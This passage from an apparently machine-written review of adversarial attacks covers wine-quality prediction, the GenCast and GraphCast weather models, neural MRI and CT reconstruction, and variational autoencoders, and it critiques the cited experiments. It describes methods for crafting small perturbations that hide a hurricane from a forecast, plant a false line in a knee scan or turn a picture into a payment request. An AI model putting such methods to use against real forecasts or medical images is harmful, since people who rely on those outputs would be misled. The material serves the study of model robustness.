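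In the housing data, the attack may have moved only the mean, as one would expect with so many records, even though the divergences look like evidence that it also controls uncertainty. An attack that brought the mean exactly to its target and left the variance unchanged would leave a divergence of 0.81, and the reported values are 0.82 and 0.89. Likewise, for wine, the difference in spread can account for only about 0.8 of the original divergence of 20.02.

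The wine target is also implausible. Twice the average score is nearly 12, but tasters scored the wines from 3 to 8. A buyer who saw a predicted quality above 10 would suspect a fault, so a smaller shift would probably be more useful to a fraudster.

Arce and his co-authors imagine a winery that commits fraud by declaring slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The wine itself doesn't change, so it is right to use a fixed target for the error column. They attacked a small Bayesian neural network that the agency might use. With a budget of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

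A winery that did not know the network's design could develop its attack on a different network and do almost as well. Knowing only the seven least informative of the 11 features weakened the attack much more. An attempt to raise the wine's expected value from about 1.4 to 3 then missed by 1.36, little better than no attack. In the simpler simulation, an attacker with different data and a different prior could not increase the model's uncertainty at any budget.

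### A weather forecast drawn at random

A weather forecast can be an even more tempting target, because governments and businesses act on it. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, Google's global weather model. GenCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two times, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it feeds its prediction back in. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so each run gives a different forecast. Forecasters make several runs, called an ensemble, and estimate the probability of a storm as the share of runs that contain one.

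The attacker chooses a region and a quantity, such as the lowest wind speed around London, and looks for changes to the two input states that raise or lower it. A two-day forecast needs four steps, each with 40 rounds of noise removal. Computing a gradient through all 160 rounds would take too much memory and time, so Imgrund and his co-authors used two rounds per step, one starting from a high noise level and one from a low level. They recomputed the gradient 50 times with new noise each time, which favours changes that work for many random draws rather than just one. A version with a single round per step achieved 59% of the two-round attack's effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rainfall.

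They scored the attack by the median of five runs. If the median crossed the threshold for extreme weather, at least three of the five runs had crossed it, so the attack had made an extreme event the forecast's most likely outcome. Five runs are too few to measure smaller changes in the probability of a rare event.

The main test used 100 large towns and cities chosen at random, each with a random date in 2022, and altered the input from two days earlier. At the largest budget, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by an average of 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. About a third of that budget was enough to pass the extreme-weather thresholds for wind and temperature, and less than a fifth was enough for rainfall. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models never passed the thresholds for wind or rainfall.

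They also hid three real events from the forecast:

- For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast had the storm drop its rain over the ocean and weaken before landfall.
- For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack removed the heat but overshot, leaving 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.
- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

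### How small the changes were

Imgrund and his co-authors write in their abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to the data from a single satellite. In their experiments, however, they changed the output of data assimilation. In this step, weather services combine measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a short-range forecast to estimate the atmosphere at every point of a regular grid. In the experiments, they could alter any value on a grid with 65,160 points and over five million values for each state, and they limited only the size of the changes.

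They argue that this is realistic because a satellite in polar orbit passes over each point about twice a day. But a real attacker would control only the satellite's readings, which assimilation combines with readings from other sources. They acknowledge this, and the experiments don't show that false readings from one satellite could produce the required pattern on the grid.

The budget limits the standard deviation, over the grid, of the changes to each variable. This limit is set relative to the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state that assimilation later produces. The largest allowed "increase in noise" was 0.25% of this error's standard deviation. This could mean that the perturbation itself is 0.25% as large as the background error. It could also mean that the perturbation raises the total noise by 0.25%, which would allow a perturbation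 7% as large as the background error, because independent errors combine through their squares.

Either way, the limit applies to the whole grid, not to each point. An attacker who used a variable's whole budget at a single grid point could change the variable there by about 255 times the permitted standard deviation.

To see whether a weather service would notice, Imgrund and his co-authors applied a statistical test for excess variance, assuming that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly. The test caught about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rainfall. This is good evidence that the amount of noise doesn't reveal the attack, but the test ignores the noise's pattern. Across ten million independent errors, random noise mostly cancels along any one direction, whereas the attack lies entirely along one. The full perturbation reaches about eight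 standard deviations along its own direction on the smaller reading of the budget and more than 200 on the larger, which natural errors would almost never do. These figures are rough because real errors are correlated. A defender would also have to guess which forecast was under attack. Imgrund and his co-authors accept that a check for physical inconsistencies might work better.

### Which weather is the true one

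For the fabricated events, the reference output is GenCast's clean forecast. This choice is better supported for the three hidden events, because they happened and the clean forecasts had predicted them. The record of what happened comes from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The attack on the 2022 forecasts also started from ERA5 states.

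False readings do not change the atmosphere, so a forecast can still be judged against the weather that follows. By that standard, hiding Katrina is plainly harmful. But as with the overstated house size, even a perfect model would be wrong if it were given false readings. To tell whether GenCast itself made an error, one has to compare its forecast with what the atmosphere would have done if the altered readings had been true.

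The atmosphere might have done something very different, because it is chaotic and small differences between two states grow until the weather is unrelated. Suppose that a slightly stronger wind would have carried the real hurricane to Florida instead of Louisiana. A model that moved the hurricane when the attacker raised the wind would then be right, and one that ignored the change would be wrong. A small change in the input can therefore change the true value much more here than in the house-price example.

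One way to separate the two kinds of sensitivity is to run the same altered state through a physics-based model. Meteorologists have long looked for the small initial change that grows fastest, which is the same optimization problem as an untargeted attack. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) compares such changes in an AI model and in the physics-based model WRF. The changes grew rapidly in both models and strongly affected the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. This suggests that much of the sensitivity comes from the atmosphere, at least for changes of this kind.

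Other follow-up work points to faults in the models. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked GraphCast, another Google model. They could steer its cyclones, but the altered forecasts were blurrier and had gradients of temperature, pressure-level height and wind that a real storm would not have. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to search for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere rather than changes that exploit quirks of the model.

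Attackers can't produce every forecast they want. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) tried to move GraphCast's cyclones onto chosen tracks, which in one test were an average of 440 km from the original ones. Some targets were unreachable because no input within the perturbation budget would make GraphCast produce the necessary forecast. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also report targeted attacks that are hard to detect. None of these results shows whether the real atmosphere would have followed the altered forecast.

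### When a weather model is not sensitive enough

AI weather models can also react too little to small changes in their input. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, added tiny random perturbations to the starting states of several models. In physics-based models, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which smaller initial errors grow faster, so better measurements eventually stop improving the forecast. The AI models were chaotic, but their errors grew at the same moderate rate whatever their initial size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise found that four recent AI models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

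This doesn't contradict the attack on GenCast. A model can respond too weakly to perturbations in most directions and too strongly in a few, and random perturbations mostly miss those few.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, a set of four AI models that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, small errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour model runs 24 times as often, so accumulated mistakes could explain part of this drop. But the researchers found the same trade-off in a simplified simulation of the atmosphere, where they could control exactly what the training data left out. A model trained only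 on the large, slow motions predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything.

Responding weakly to small perturbations can therefore be an error even when it improves the average forecast. This complicates adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its output steady. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) point out in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for the European weather centre ECMWF, that small changes in the weather "should often produce very different outcomes". They recommend adversarial training only against perturbations that change the forecast when they should not.

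Detecting those perturbations requires an independent prediction of how the atmosphere would respond. Physics-based models can provide one, and Mahendran and his co-authors consider them much harder to attack because searching for a damaging perturbation would take too much time and money. They also note that nobody has seen an attack on an AI forecast outside research. Imgrund and his co-authors are less confident that a second forecast would help. If an attack hides a storm, nothing prompts the forecaster to check. If the two forecasts disagree about a storm, the AI model may be right, since it sometimes predicts extreme weather earlier and more accurately.

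## Medical scans reconstructed by neural networks

Medical scans, like weather forecasts, start from incomplete measurements. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly brightness varies at each scale and in each direction, and software turns them into a picture. Computed tomography (CT) records X-ray projections from different angles. Both are inverse problems, in which someone has to work backwards from measurements to whatever produced them:

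m = Ax + e

Here x is the image, the matrix A represents the scanner, e is noise, and m is the list of readings. Scans often take fewer readings than the image has pixels, to shorten an MRI scan or reduce the radiation dose in CT. An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, but a scan that records a quarter of the frequencies gives only 16,384 readings.

### Many images for the same readings

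Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, so A = (1, 1). A reading of 2 could come from (2, 0), (0, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 2. Changes that leave the readings the same, such as (1, −1), form the null space of A. In the MRI example, the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

Choosing one image therefore takes an extra assumption. Classical methods assume that images are simple in some sense. Of the images that fit the readings, total-variation minimization selects one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels, which here is (1, 1). A related method, ℓ1 minimization, looks for an image made from only a few patterns. A neural network instead learns from examples of readings paired with images. If (2, 0) and (0, 2) were equally common in its training set, a network trained on squared error would return their average, (1, 1), which matches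 neither. If the training set contained only (2, 0), the network would return (2, 0) even for a patient whose true image is (0, 2).

An image with a tumour and one without may both fit the readings, but only one is right for the patient, whereas in colorization a red car and a blue car can both be acceptable. Researchers can approximate the right image by making a reference image from a full scan, then give the network only some of that scan's readings. The reference contains some noise, but it is much better than anything available for colorization.

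### When accuracy requires sensitivity

Now suppose the scanner records both pixels, but the second only faintly, so A = diag(1, 0.01). The images (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the readings (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). A method that recovers both images must turn a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1, so it magnifies noise in the second reading a hundredfold. A method that ignores the second reading is stable against this noise but cannot tell the images apart. If the noise can reach 0.01, the readings (1, 0.01) could come from either image, and no method can guarantee an error below 0.5.

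Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove a general version ("kernel" is another name for the null space). Suppose that a method recovers two images, x and x′, with errors below η, and that their readings differ by at most η. The two reconstructions must then differ by more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, so the method magnifies the difference in the readings by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

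The proof applies to any continuous method, whether or not it uses a neural network. Requiring the reconstruction to reproduce the readings doesn't help, because a method that recovers both images perfectly already meets that requirement.

In one demonstration, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover an image both with and without a small tumour. The tumour had an ℓ2 norm of 0.4, but it changed the scan's readings by only 0.0056 because the scan took mainly low frequencies, where the tumour barely registered. To recover both images, the network had to magnify the difference about 70 times. Small perturbations then made it show a tumour that was absent or hide one that was present. A classical method avoided this instability, but it didn't show the tumour even when the patient had one.

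It isn't always clear that the network should have done better. Suppose a scanner takes one reading of a two-pixel image, with A = (1, 0.01). The image (1, 0) gives a reading of 1, and (1, 1) gives 1.01. A network that recovers both will reconstruct (1.01, 0) as (1, 1), because it also gives 1.01. An attacker can therefore create a false second pixel by brightening the first pixel of (1, 0) by 1%. No method could recover both (1.01, 0) and (1, 1), because their readings are identical.

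The theorem applies only if a method has accurately recovered two images with nearly identical readings. Classical methods come with conditions under which two sufficiently simple images never have nearly identical readings. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks for real scans have this problem.

### Artefacts and lost details

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. Like the attack on colorization, theirs looks for a small change that moves the output as far as possible, though it follows gradients instead of computing the Jacobian. It maximises

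½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where f is the network, r is a change to the image, and λ sets the penalty for a large change. The reference p is either the true image or the network's clean reconstruction. For AUTOMAP, an MRI network, this choice made a substantial difference to the artefacts.

A barely visible perturbation caused severe artefacts in three of the MRI networks. With Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, the largest perturbation produced an image that a doctor would reject, but the smallest produced artefacts that were hard to dismiss as unphysical. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol the researchers had added to a brain scan disappeared as the perturbation grew. One of the CT networks was only moderately unstable.

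They also added visible playing-card symbols and letters to the images to test whether the networks would preserve them. A CT network trained only on ellipses removed them all, while Deep MRI reproduced them well even though its training data contained none. Removing a visible symbol is the opposite fault to inventing a structure, because the output fails to reflect a real change in the target. Testing for only one of these faults can be misleading, because the networks that were most stable on one test tended to be unstable on the other.

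Three networks produced worse images when given more readings than they had been trained to use, and a fourth stopped improving.

These perturbations came from a deliberate search, and a scanner normally has no attacker. Gottschling and colleagues argue that random noise can also cause such failures, because every perturbation close enough to a damaging one is damaging too. This shows only that the probability is above zero, and it could still be negligible. They also tested Deep MRI with random noise and report that the worst of 100 draws, chosen by eye, produced a false dark area in the heart, with similar artefacts from the worst of 20 draws and from a single draw. These tests support the claim better than the theoretical argument does, but they cover only one network and don't show how often such failures occur.

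### Attacking the classical methods too

Antun and colleagues also gave the perturbed readings to a classical method. It reconstructed the images without the artefacts, so the readings still contained enough information for a good image. But the team had designed the perturbations to fool the networks, so the classical method might have had weaknesses that they never looked for.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, looked for them. They trained more than 25 networks and attacked both the networks and total-variation minimization. For each method, they searched for the noise e that maximises

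‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

Total-variation minimization is an iterative procedure with no simple formula for its output, so they calculated the gradient by working back through its steps. They ran each search from several random starting points and kept the worst result.

They found networks at least as robust as total-variation minimization in every setting, including simulated signals, handwritten digits, artificial images of ellipses, and knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data. Worst-case noise did more damage than random noise to both kinds of method, by a similar margin. On the knee scans, the networks had smaller errors than total-variation minimization both with and without an attack.

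The errors looked different, however. Total-variation minimization blurred fine details, which made the knee look like an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp, but large perturbations added tiny false blood vessels to the fat around the joint. The ℓ2 error measures both as differences in pixel values, but a doctor can see that an image is blurred and may not be able to tell that a vessel is false.

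On the artificial images, the strongest attacks caused extra ellipses to appear in the networks' reconstructions. Genzel and colleagues applied total-variation minimization to the same altered readings and got the same ellipses. They concluded that the ellipses were real features that the attack had put into the readings, not errors introduced by the networks. By that account, the reconstructions are wrong about the original image but reasonable given the altered readings.

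A stable reconstruction doesn't protect a program that interprets the image. With a classifier attached to each reconstruction method, small perturbations left a handwritten 9 recognisable in the reconstruction but made the classifier misidentify it. This happened with total-variation minimization as well as with the networks.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four reconstruction methods on 10 knee scans. Two were trained networks, a standard U-Net and the more accurate VarNet. The others were ℓ1 minimization and ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They designed perturbations for each method and tested them on all four. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1 minimization, and vice versa.

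They warn against ranking the methods by these results, because none of the searches is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

They also measured how accurately each method reproduced small injuries and other abnormalities in 22 knee scans. VarNet did best, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimization, the same order as for overall image quality. So in these scans, the more accurate methods did not lose more small details. This is consistent with the theorem about accuracy and stability, which applies to details that barely affect the readings.

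### Why the experiments disagree

| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues | Darestani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods attacked | Networks only | Networks and total variation | Trained networks, an untrained network and ℓ1 minimization |
| What the attacker changes | Mainly the image | The readings | The readings |
| Limit on the change | A penalty on its size | A fixed ℓ2 budget | A fixed ℓ2 budget |
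| Main evidence | Visible artefacts | Error against the true image | Loss of image quality |

The first row accounts for much of the disagreement. Darestani and colleagues point out that a classical method can resist perturbations made for a network and still be vulnerable to perturbations made for the classical method itself. Testing the claim that the classical method is more robust therefore requires attacking it separately.

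Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the readings during training and found that a network trained without it could become unstable. In the faint-pixel example, the most accurate rule without noise multiplies the second reading by 100. If the pixel's value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best multiplier is 50. Training with this noise therefore halves the sensitivity, but it also halves the pixel's brightness in the reconstruction. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) likewise argues that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high, but often fail to reach high accuracy when it is low.

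Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier tests had been trained without noise. This can't fully explain the instability, because AUTOMAP was unstable even though, according to Antun and colleagues, its training data included noise.

Whether the attacker changes the image or the readings affects what counts as an error. With A = diag(1, 0.01), exact inversion divides the second reading by 0.01. If an attacker brightens the second pixel by 0.01, the reconstruction brightens by 0.01, which is correct. If the attacker adds 0.01 to the second reading, the reconstruction is wrong by 1. For MRI with a single receiver coil, the distinction matters less, because in the standard model any change to the readings corresponds to an equally large change in the image.

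The choice of which frequencies to record also affects how vulnerable a reconstruction is to attack. In their main knee experiment, Genzel and colleagues recorded frequencies along lines radiating from the centre. When they switched to parallel lines, the pattern used in the fastMRI challenge, attacks produced line-shaped artefacts with both a network and total-variation minimization. The parallel pattern recorded more frequencies, about 23% instead of 17%, but made some image features harder to detect.

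Mathematical guarantees for classical methods don't settle the dispute either. The error of total-variation minimization is at most a constant times the size of the noise, provided that the image has few changes in brightness and the measurements are suitable. Images of real knees meet the first condition only approximately, and the error can still be large if the constant is large.

### A false line in a knee

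Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, note that researchers still haven't reached a consensus. They developed a targeted attack, which tries to add a chosen detail to an image. They took the network's reconstruction from unaltered readings, drew a short white line in the centre, and searched for a change to the readings that would make the network produce the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The attack doesn't need the true image, because the attacker drew the line and so knows it isn't part of the patient.

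The researchers tested a U-Net and VarNet on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. To show how little the readings had changed, they converted the clean and altered readings into images with a basic Fourier method instead of a network. The table gives the average PSNR between the two sets of images.

| Network | Scans | Images made without a network (dB) | Network reconstructions (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
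| U-Net | Knee, one coil | 55.60 | 34.24 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 50.35 | 28.48 |
| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 61.72 | 26.00 |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.69 | 31.70 |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.10 | 41.72 |

The reconstructions changed much more than the basic images, although VarNet's changed far less than the U-Net's on brain scans. The distortions often spread well beyond the line and sometimes altered the shape of the knee joint, even though the attack was supposed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Buğday and colleagues treat the near-zero value of the attack's objective as a sign of success, but the size of a squared error depends on the scale of the pixel values, so a tiny value doesn't by itself show that the line appeared as planned.

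They then tried to detect the false details by comparing each network's image with a total-variation reconstruction from the same readings. Three standard measures, including PSNR, gave almost the same range of values with and without an attack, probably because the two methods already produce quite different images and a short line adds little to an average over all the pixels. They also assumed that total-variation minimization would remain stable, but did not attack it to check.

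Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations. Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested only perturbations found by a search, not random noise of the same size.

False details appear in clinical scans even without an attacker. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a neural-network method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained artefacts that were absent from the standard scans. Some artefacts looked like signs of disease, but other images of the same patients ruled disease out. The study compared fast scans processed by a network with standard scans, so these figures don't separate the effect of the network from that of taking fewer readings.

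### How large a false detail can be

Iagaru and colleagues try to calculate this risk from the scanner instead of attacking a particular network. They define the feasible set for given readings as all the realistic images that could have produced those readings, allowing for noise. With the faint second pixel and noise of up to 0.01, the images (1, 0) and (1, 1) can belong to the same feasible set, so a method could add or remove a detail of size 1 without contradicting the readings.

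If a method returns only realistic images that fit the readings, then provably no false detail can be larger than the greatest distance between two realistic images that fit the same readings. This limit depends on the scanner, the noise and the range of realistic images, but not on the network. A program can estimate it from sample images, without the true image for a new scan. But if the sample contains no patients with a rare kind of tumour, the estimate could miss the ambiguity that such tumours create.

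They also prove that small false details are unavoidable for methods that are too stable, or that fit the readings but return too narrow a range of images. The result covers diffusion models, whose output varies between runs. With A = (1, 1) and a reading of 2, a diffusion model could return (2, 0) on some runs and (0, 2) on others, which would show a doctor that more than one image fits the reading. If it always returned (2, 0), the result would seem certain but would be wrong for every patient whose true image was (0, 2).

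Some researchers therefore use the variation between runs to measure uncertainty. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this is reliable only if the model's images follow the true distribution, which is hard to ensure. The systematic review *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes diffusion models as promising for accuracy and robustness. Measuring their robustness to an attack would require many runs with and without the perturbation, as with GenCast's forecasts.

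## Variational autoencoders

The autoencoders that Balda, Behboodi and Mathar attacked give each picture one fixed latent code, whereas a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each picture a probability distribution over codes and draws one at random. Balda and colleagues tried only to make the output as wrong as possible, but most attacks on VAEs are targeted. They slightly alter a picture of one thing so that the VAE outputs a picture of something else.

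As with other autoencoders, the true target is the input, but it is hard to say how much the output must differ from the input before it counts as wrong. Researchers have tried to define this using class labels, distances and probabilities.

### Encoding, sampling and decoding

For each entry of the latent code, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then calculates the entry as

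z = μ + σ·η

where η is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The decoder turns the completed code into a picture.

The training loss has two parts. The reconstruction loss measures how far the decoder's picture is from the input. The second part is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. For a single entry, it is

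½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The divergence for an entry is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, but such an entry carries no information about the picture. An entry with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 identifies the picture much more precisely, but adds 3.8 to the divergence. The reconstruction loss therefore favours precise codes that lie far apart, while the divergence pulls their means towards 0 and their standard deviations towards 1. In a well-trained VAE, similar codes give similar pictures, and the decoder can generate a new picture from a code drawn from the prior.

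### A kitten that arrives as a payment request

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which a sender and a receiver share a VAE and save bandwidth by transmitting only latent codes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot change the transmitted data, so the attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code, which the receiver's decoder turns into a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

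The sender and receiver could also be the same person, who stores compressed pictures and opens them later. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) gives the example of a contract that changes into a different one during transmission.

### Three ways to find the perturbation

Kos and his co-authors look for an altered picture x* that minimises

λ‖x* − x‖ + attack loss

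where x is the original and λ sets how strongly the search avoids visible changes. Their three attacks differ only in the attack loss.

The classifier attack starts by training a classifier on the VAE's latent codes, leaving the VAE unchanged. The encoder and the new classifier together form an ordinary image classifier, so the usual attacks will work on it. The attacker needs labelled examples of the target class and at least one other class. The weakness is that the classifier can confidently label a code as a zero even if it is unlike the code of any real picture. The decoder may then produce an image that nobody would read as a zero.

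In the reconstruction-loss attack, the attacker chooses a target image and passes it through the VAE. The attacker then alters the original image until its reconstruction matches the target's, which requires running the decoder at every step of the search.

The latent attack also starts from a target picture but compares only the codes. If zₜ is the target's code, the attack loss is

‖zₜ − encoder(x*)‖

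The attacker doesn't need to run the decoder, because it will produce the target's reconstruction if the two codes match. The attacker can also average the codes of several pictures, for example to get a digit with a particular slant or line thickness.

An untargeted version of the latent attack, which pushed the picture's code as far as possible from its original value, usually failed. The distance between codes has no upper limit, so the search could always increase it by distorting the picture further. A fixed perturbation budget would have prevented this unlimited distortion.

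### Digits, house numbers and faces

Most of the results come from a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, which makes the reconstructions sharper. Kos and his co-authors used the mean code μ instead of a random draw, and found that sampling usually made little visible difference.

Kos and colleagues measured success by passing the altered picture through the VAE, encoding the output again, and giving the new code to the classifier. A targeted attack succeeded if the classifier predicted the class the attacker had chosen. Each success rate below is the average of the rates they report for the 90 pairs of different digits. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

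| Attack | Success, MNIST | Success, SVHN | Mean ℓ2 change, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 22% | – | 3.36 | 277 |
| Reconstruction loss | 84% | 3% | 3.68 | 734 |
| Latent | 78% | 51% | 2.96 | 236 |

When the classifier received the code of the altered picture directly, the classifier attack on MNIST fooled it almost every time, but the reconstructions often failed to show the target digit. When the target was a 4, no reconstruction counted as a success, and most looked like a 5. On SVHN, Kos and his co-authors found no setting that made this attack effective.

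On MNIST, the reconstruction-loss attack aimed at a single picture and the latent attack at the average code of a class, so the figures don't show that the reconstruction-loss attack is stronger. Kos and his co-authors also compared the two attacks on the same target pictures, and report identical success rates for all 90 pairs. They say this is expected because the targets are the same. But two different searches are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place on every pair, so the figures in one table may have been copied from the other by mistake.

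On SVHN, with zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about five from the reconstruction-loss attack. But the latent attack changed some inputs too much. In a sample of 12, it made 11 reconstructions look like zeros, though two of the altered photographs already looked like zeros, so reconstructing them as zeros would not be an error. Two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas.

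CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has no natural classes, so Kos and his co-authors left out the classifier attack and judged the results by eye. Most reconstructions from the latent attack resembled the target face, and those from the reconstruction-loss attack were even better.

### How the oracle brings labels back

Kos and his co-authors define a targeted adversarial example as the solution to

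minimise ‖x* − x‖ subject to Oracle(G(x*)) = yₜ

Here G is the whole VAE, yₜ is the attacker's target class, and the oracle is anything that reliably determines whether a picture belongs to that class. The VAE learns without labels, but the definition assumes that the VAE's inputs fall into meaningful classes and that its output normally belongs to the same class as its input. In practice, a classifier takes the place of the oracle.

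This solves the problem of tolerance by turning reconstruction back into classification. An output that differs from the input in every pixel is still right if both show a 7. The classes don't have to be digits. If a forger wanted the same digit in different handwriting, the oracle would have to recognise handwriting.

No list of document types would let an oracle catch the fraud in the contract example, because an output with a different sum of money is still a contract. Gondim-Ribeiro and co-authors object that the score works only for labelled data and measures whether the output belongs to the target's class rather than whether it looks like the target.

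The definition also does not require the altered input to keep its original class. It relies on the perturbation being too small to change the class, which was not always true for the house numbers. Calling the oracle again, on x* itself, would exclude those cases.

Using a classifier as the oracle causes a further problem, because it classifies codes from the same encoder that the attack has just fooled. Encoding the reconstruction instead of the altered picture reduces the problem, and Kos and his co-authors report that it made the classifier 60% more accurate on average. But the classifier can still mislabel a poor reconstruction. On SVHN, the reconstruction-loss attack rarely produced the target digit, yet the classifier assigned a digit other than the original in 8% to 43% of cases, depending on the original and target digits. For each original digit, this rate varied little with the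 target, so many of these apparent successes were probably ordinary classifier errors.

### A gradual trade-off

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had developed a latent attack at about the same time. They compare the whole distributions of the two codes by their KL divergence, rather than just the means. If both distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence for one entry is

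(μₐ − μₜ)² / 2σ²

where μₐ and μₜ are the means for the altered picture and the target. A gap of 0.2 costs 2 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.02 when σ is 1. The attack therefore concentrates on the entries that the encoder specifies precisely and tolerates gaps in those that sampling would blur anyway.

They had first tried to attack the output directly, by bringing it closer to the target picture, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Kos et al. suspect that this attack was similar to their own reconstruction-loss attack, which they found very successful. The two teams' results for SVHN are compatible, since the attack mostly failed there for Kos et al. too. Their results for MNIST could differ because Kos et al. mainly attacked a VAE-GAN. Kos et al. also chose an easier target, the VAE's reconstruction of the target picture. The decoder can certainly produce that reconstruction, but it may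 be unable to produce the target picture itself.

Tabacof and colleagues avoided having to define success by varying the weight on the size of the perturbation. For each of 25 pairs of pictures, they tried 100 weights and measured how far the input was from the original and how far the output was from the target. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged. Larger ones brought it closer to the target nearly in proportion to their size, until it matched the target's reconstruction. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

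Tabacof and his co-authors found the same gradual trade-off inside classifiers, although a small extra change can suddenly switch a classifier's label. A classifier converts its internal scores into probabilities, and in a two-class case the difference between the scores is the log-odds. If each unit of distortion raises the log-odds of the wrong label by 2, starting from −4, the probability of that label goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The log-odds rise steadily, but the label switches at 50%. An autoencoder has no such switch, so any threshold for success has to come from outside the model.

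### Distortion curves

Gondim-Ribeiro and his co-authors combined these measurements into a single score. They plotted the distance from the altered input to the original on the horizontal axis, scaled so that the distance from the original to the target is 1. The vertical axis shows the distance from the output to the target, scaled from 1 for the reconstruction of the original to 0 for the reconstruction of the target. The score is the area under the curve, which can be calculated without labels or a success threshold. A larger area means that the model resisted the attack better.

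If the output's distance from the target falls linearly and reaches zero when the input has gone halfway to the target, the area is a triangle of ½ × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. An autoencoder that copied every picture perfectly would score 0.5, because the attacker could do no better than blend the two pictures. An input 30% of the way to the target would then give an output 30% of the way there.

They tested simple and convolutional VAEs and DRAW, a VAE that builds up a picture over several steps. DRAW can also use attention to select which part of the picture to work on at each step. They tried 51 weights for each of 20 pairs of pictures from each dataset. The table gives the area averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

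| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

For the simple VAE, attacking the output was almost as effective as attacking the code. This doesn't fully settle the disagreement over blurring, because the vertical axis uses the ℓ2 distance between pictures. A blurred mixture of the original and the target is closer to the target than the original is, so it reduces the area even if nobody would recognise the target in it. Judging by eye, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found no attack that reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

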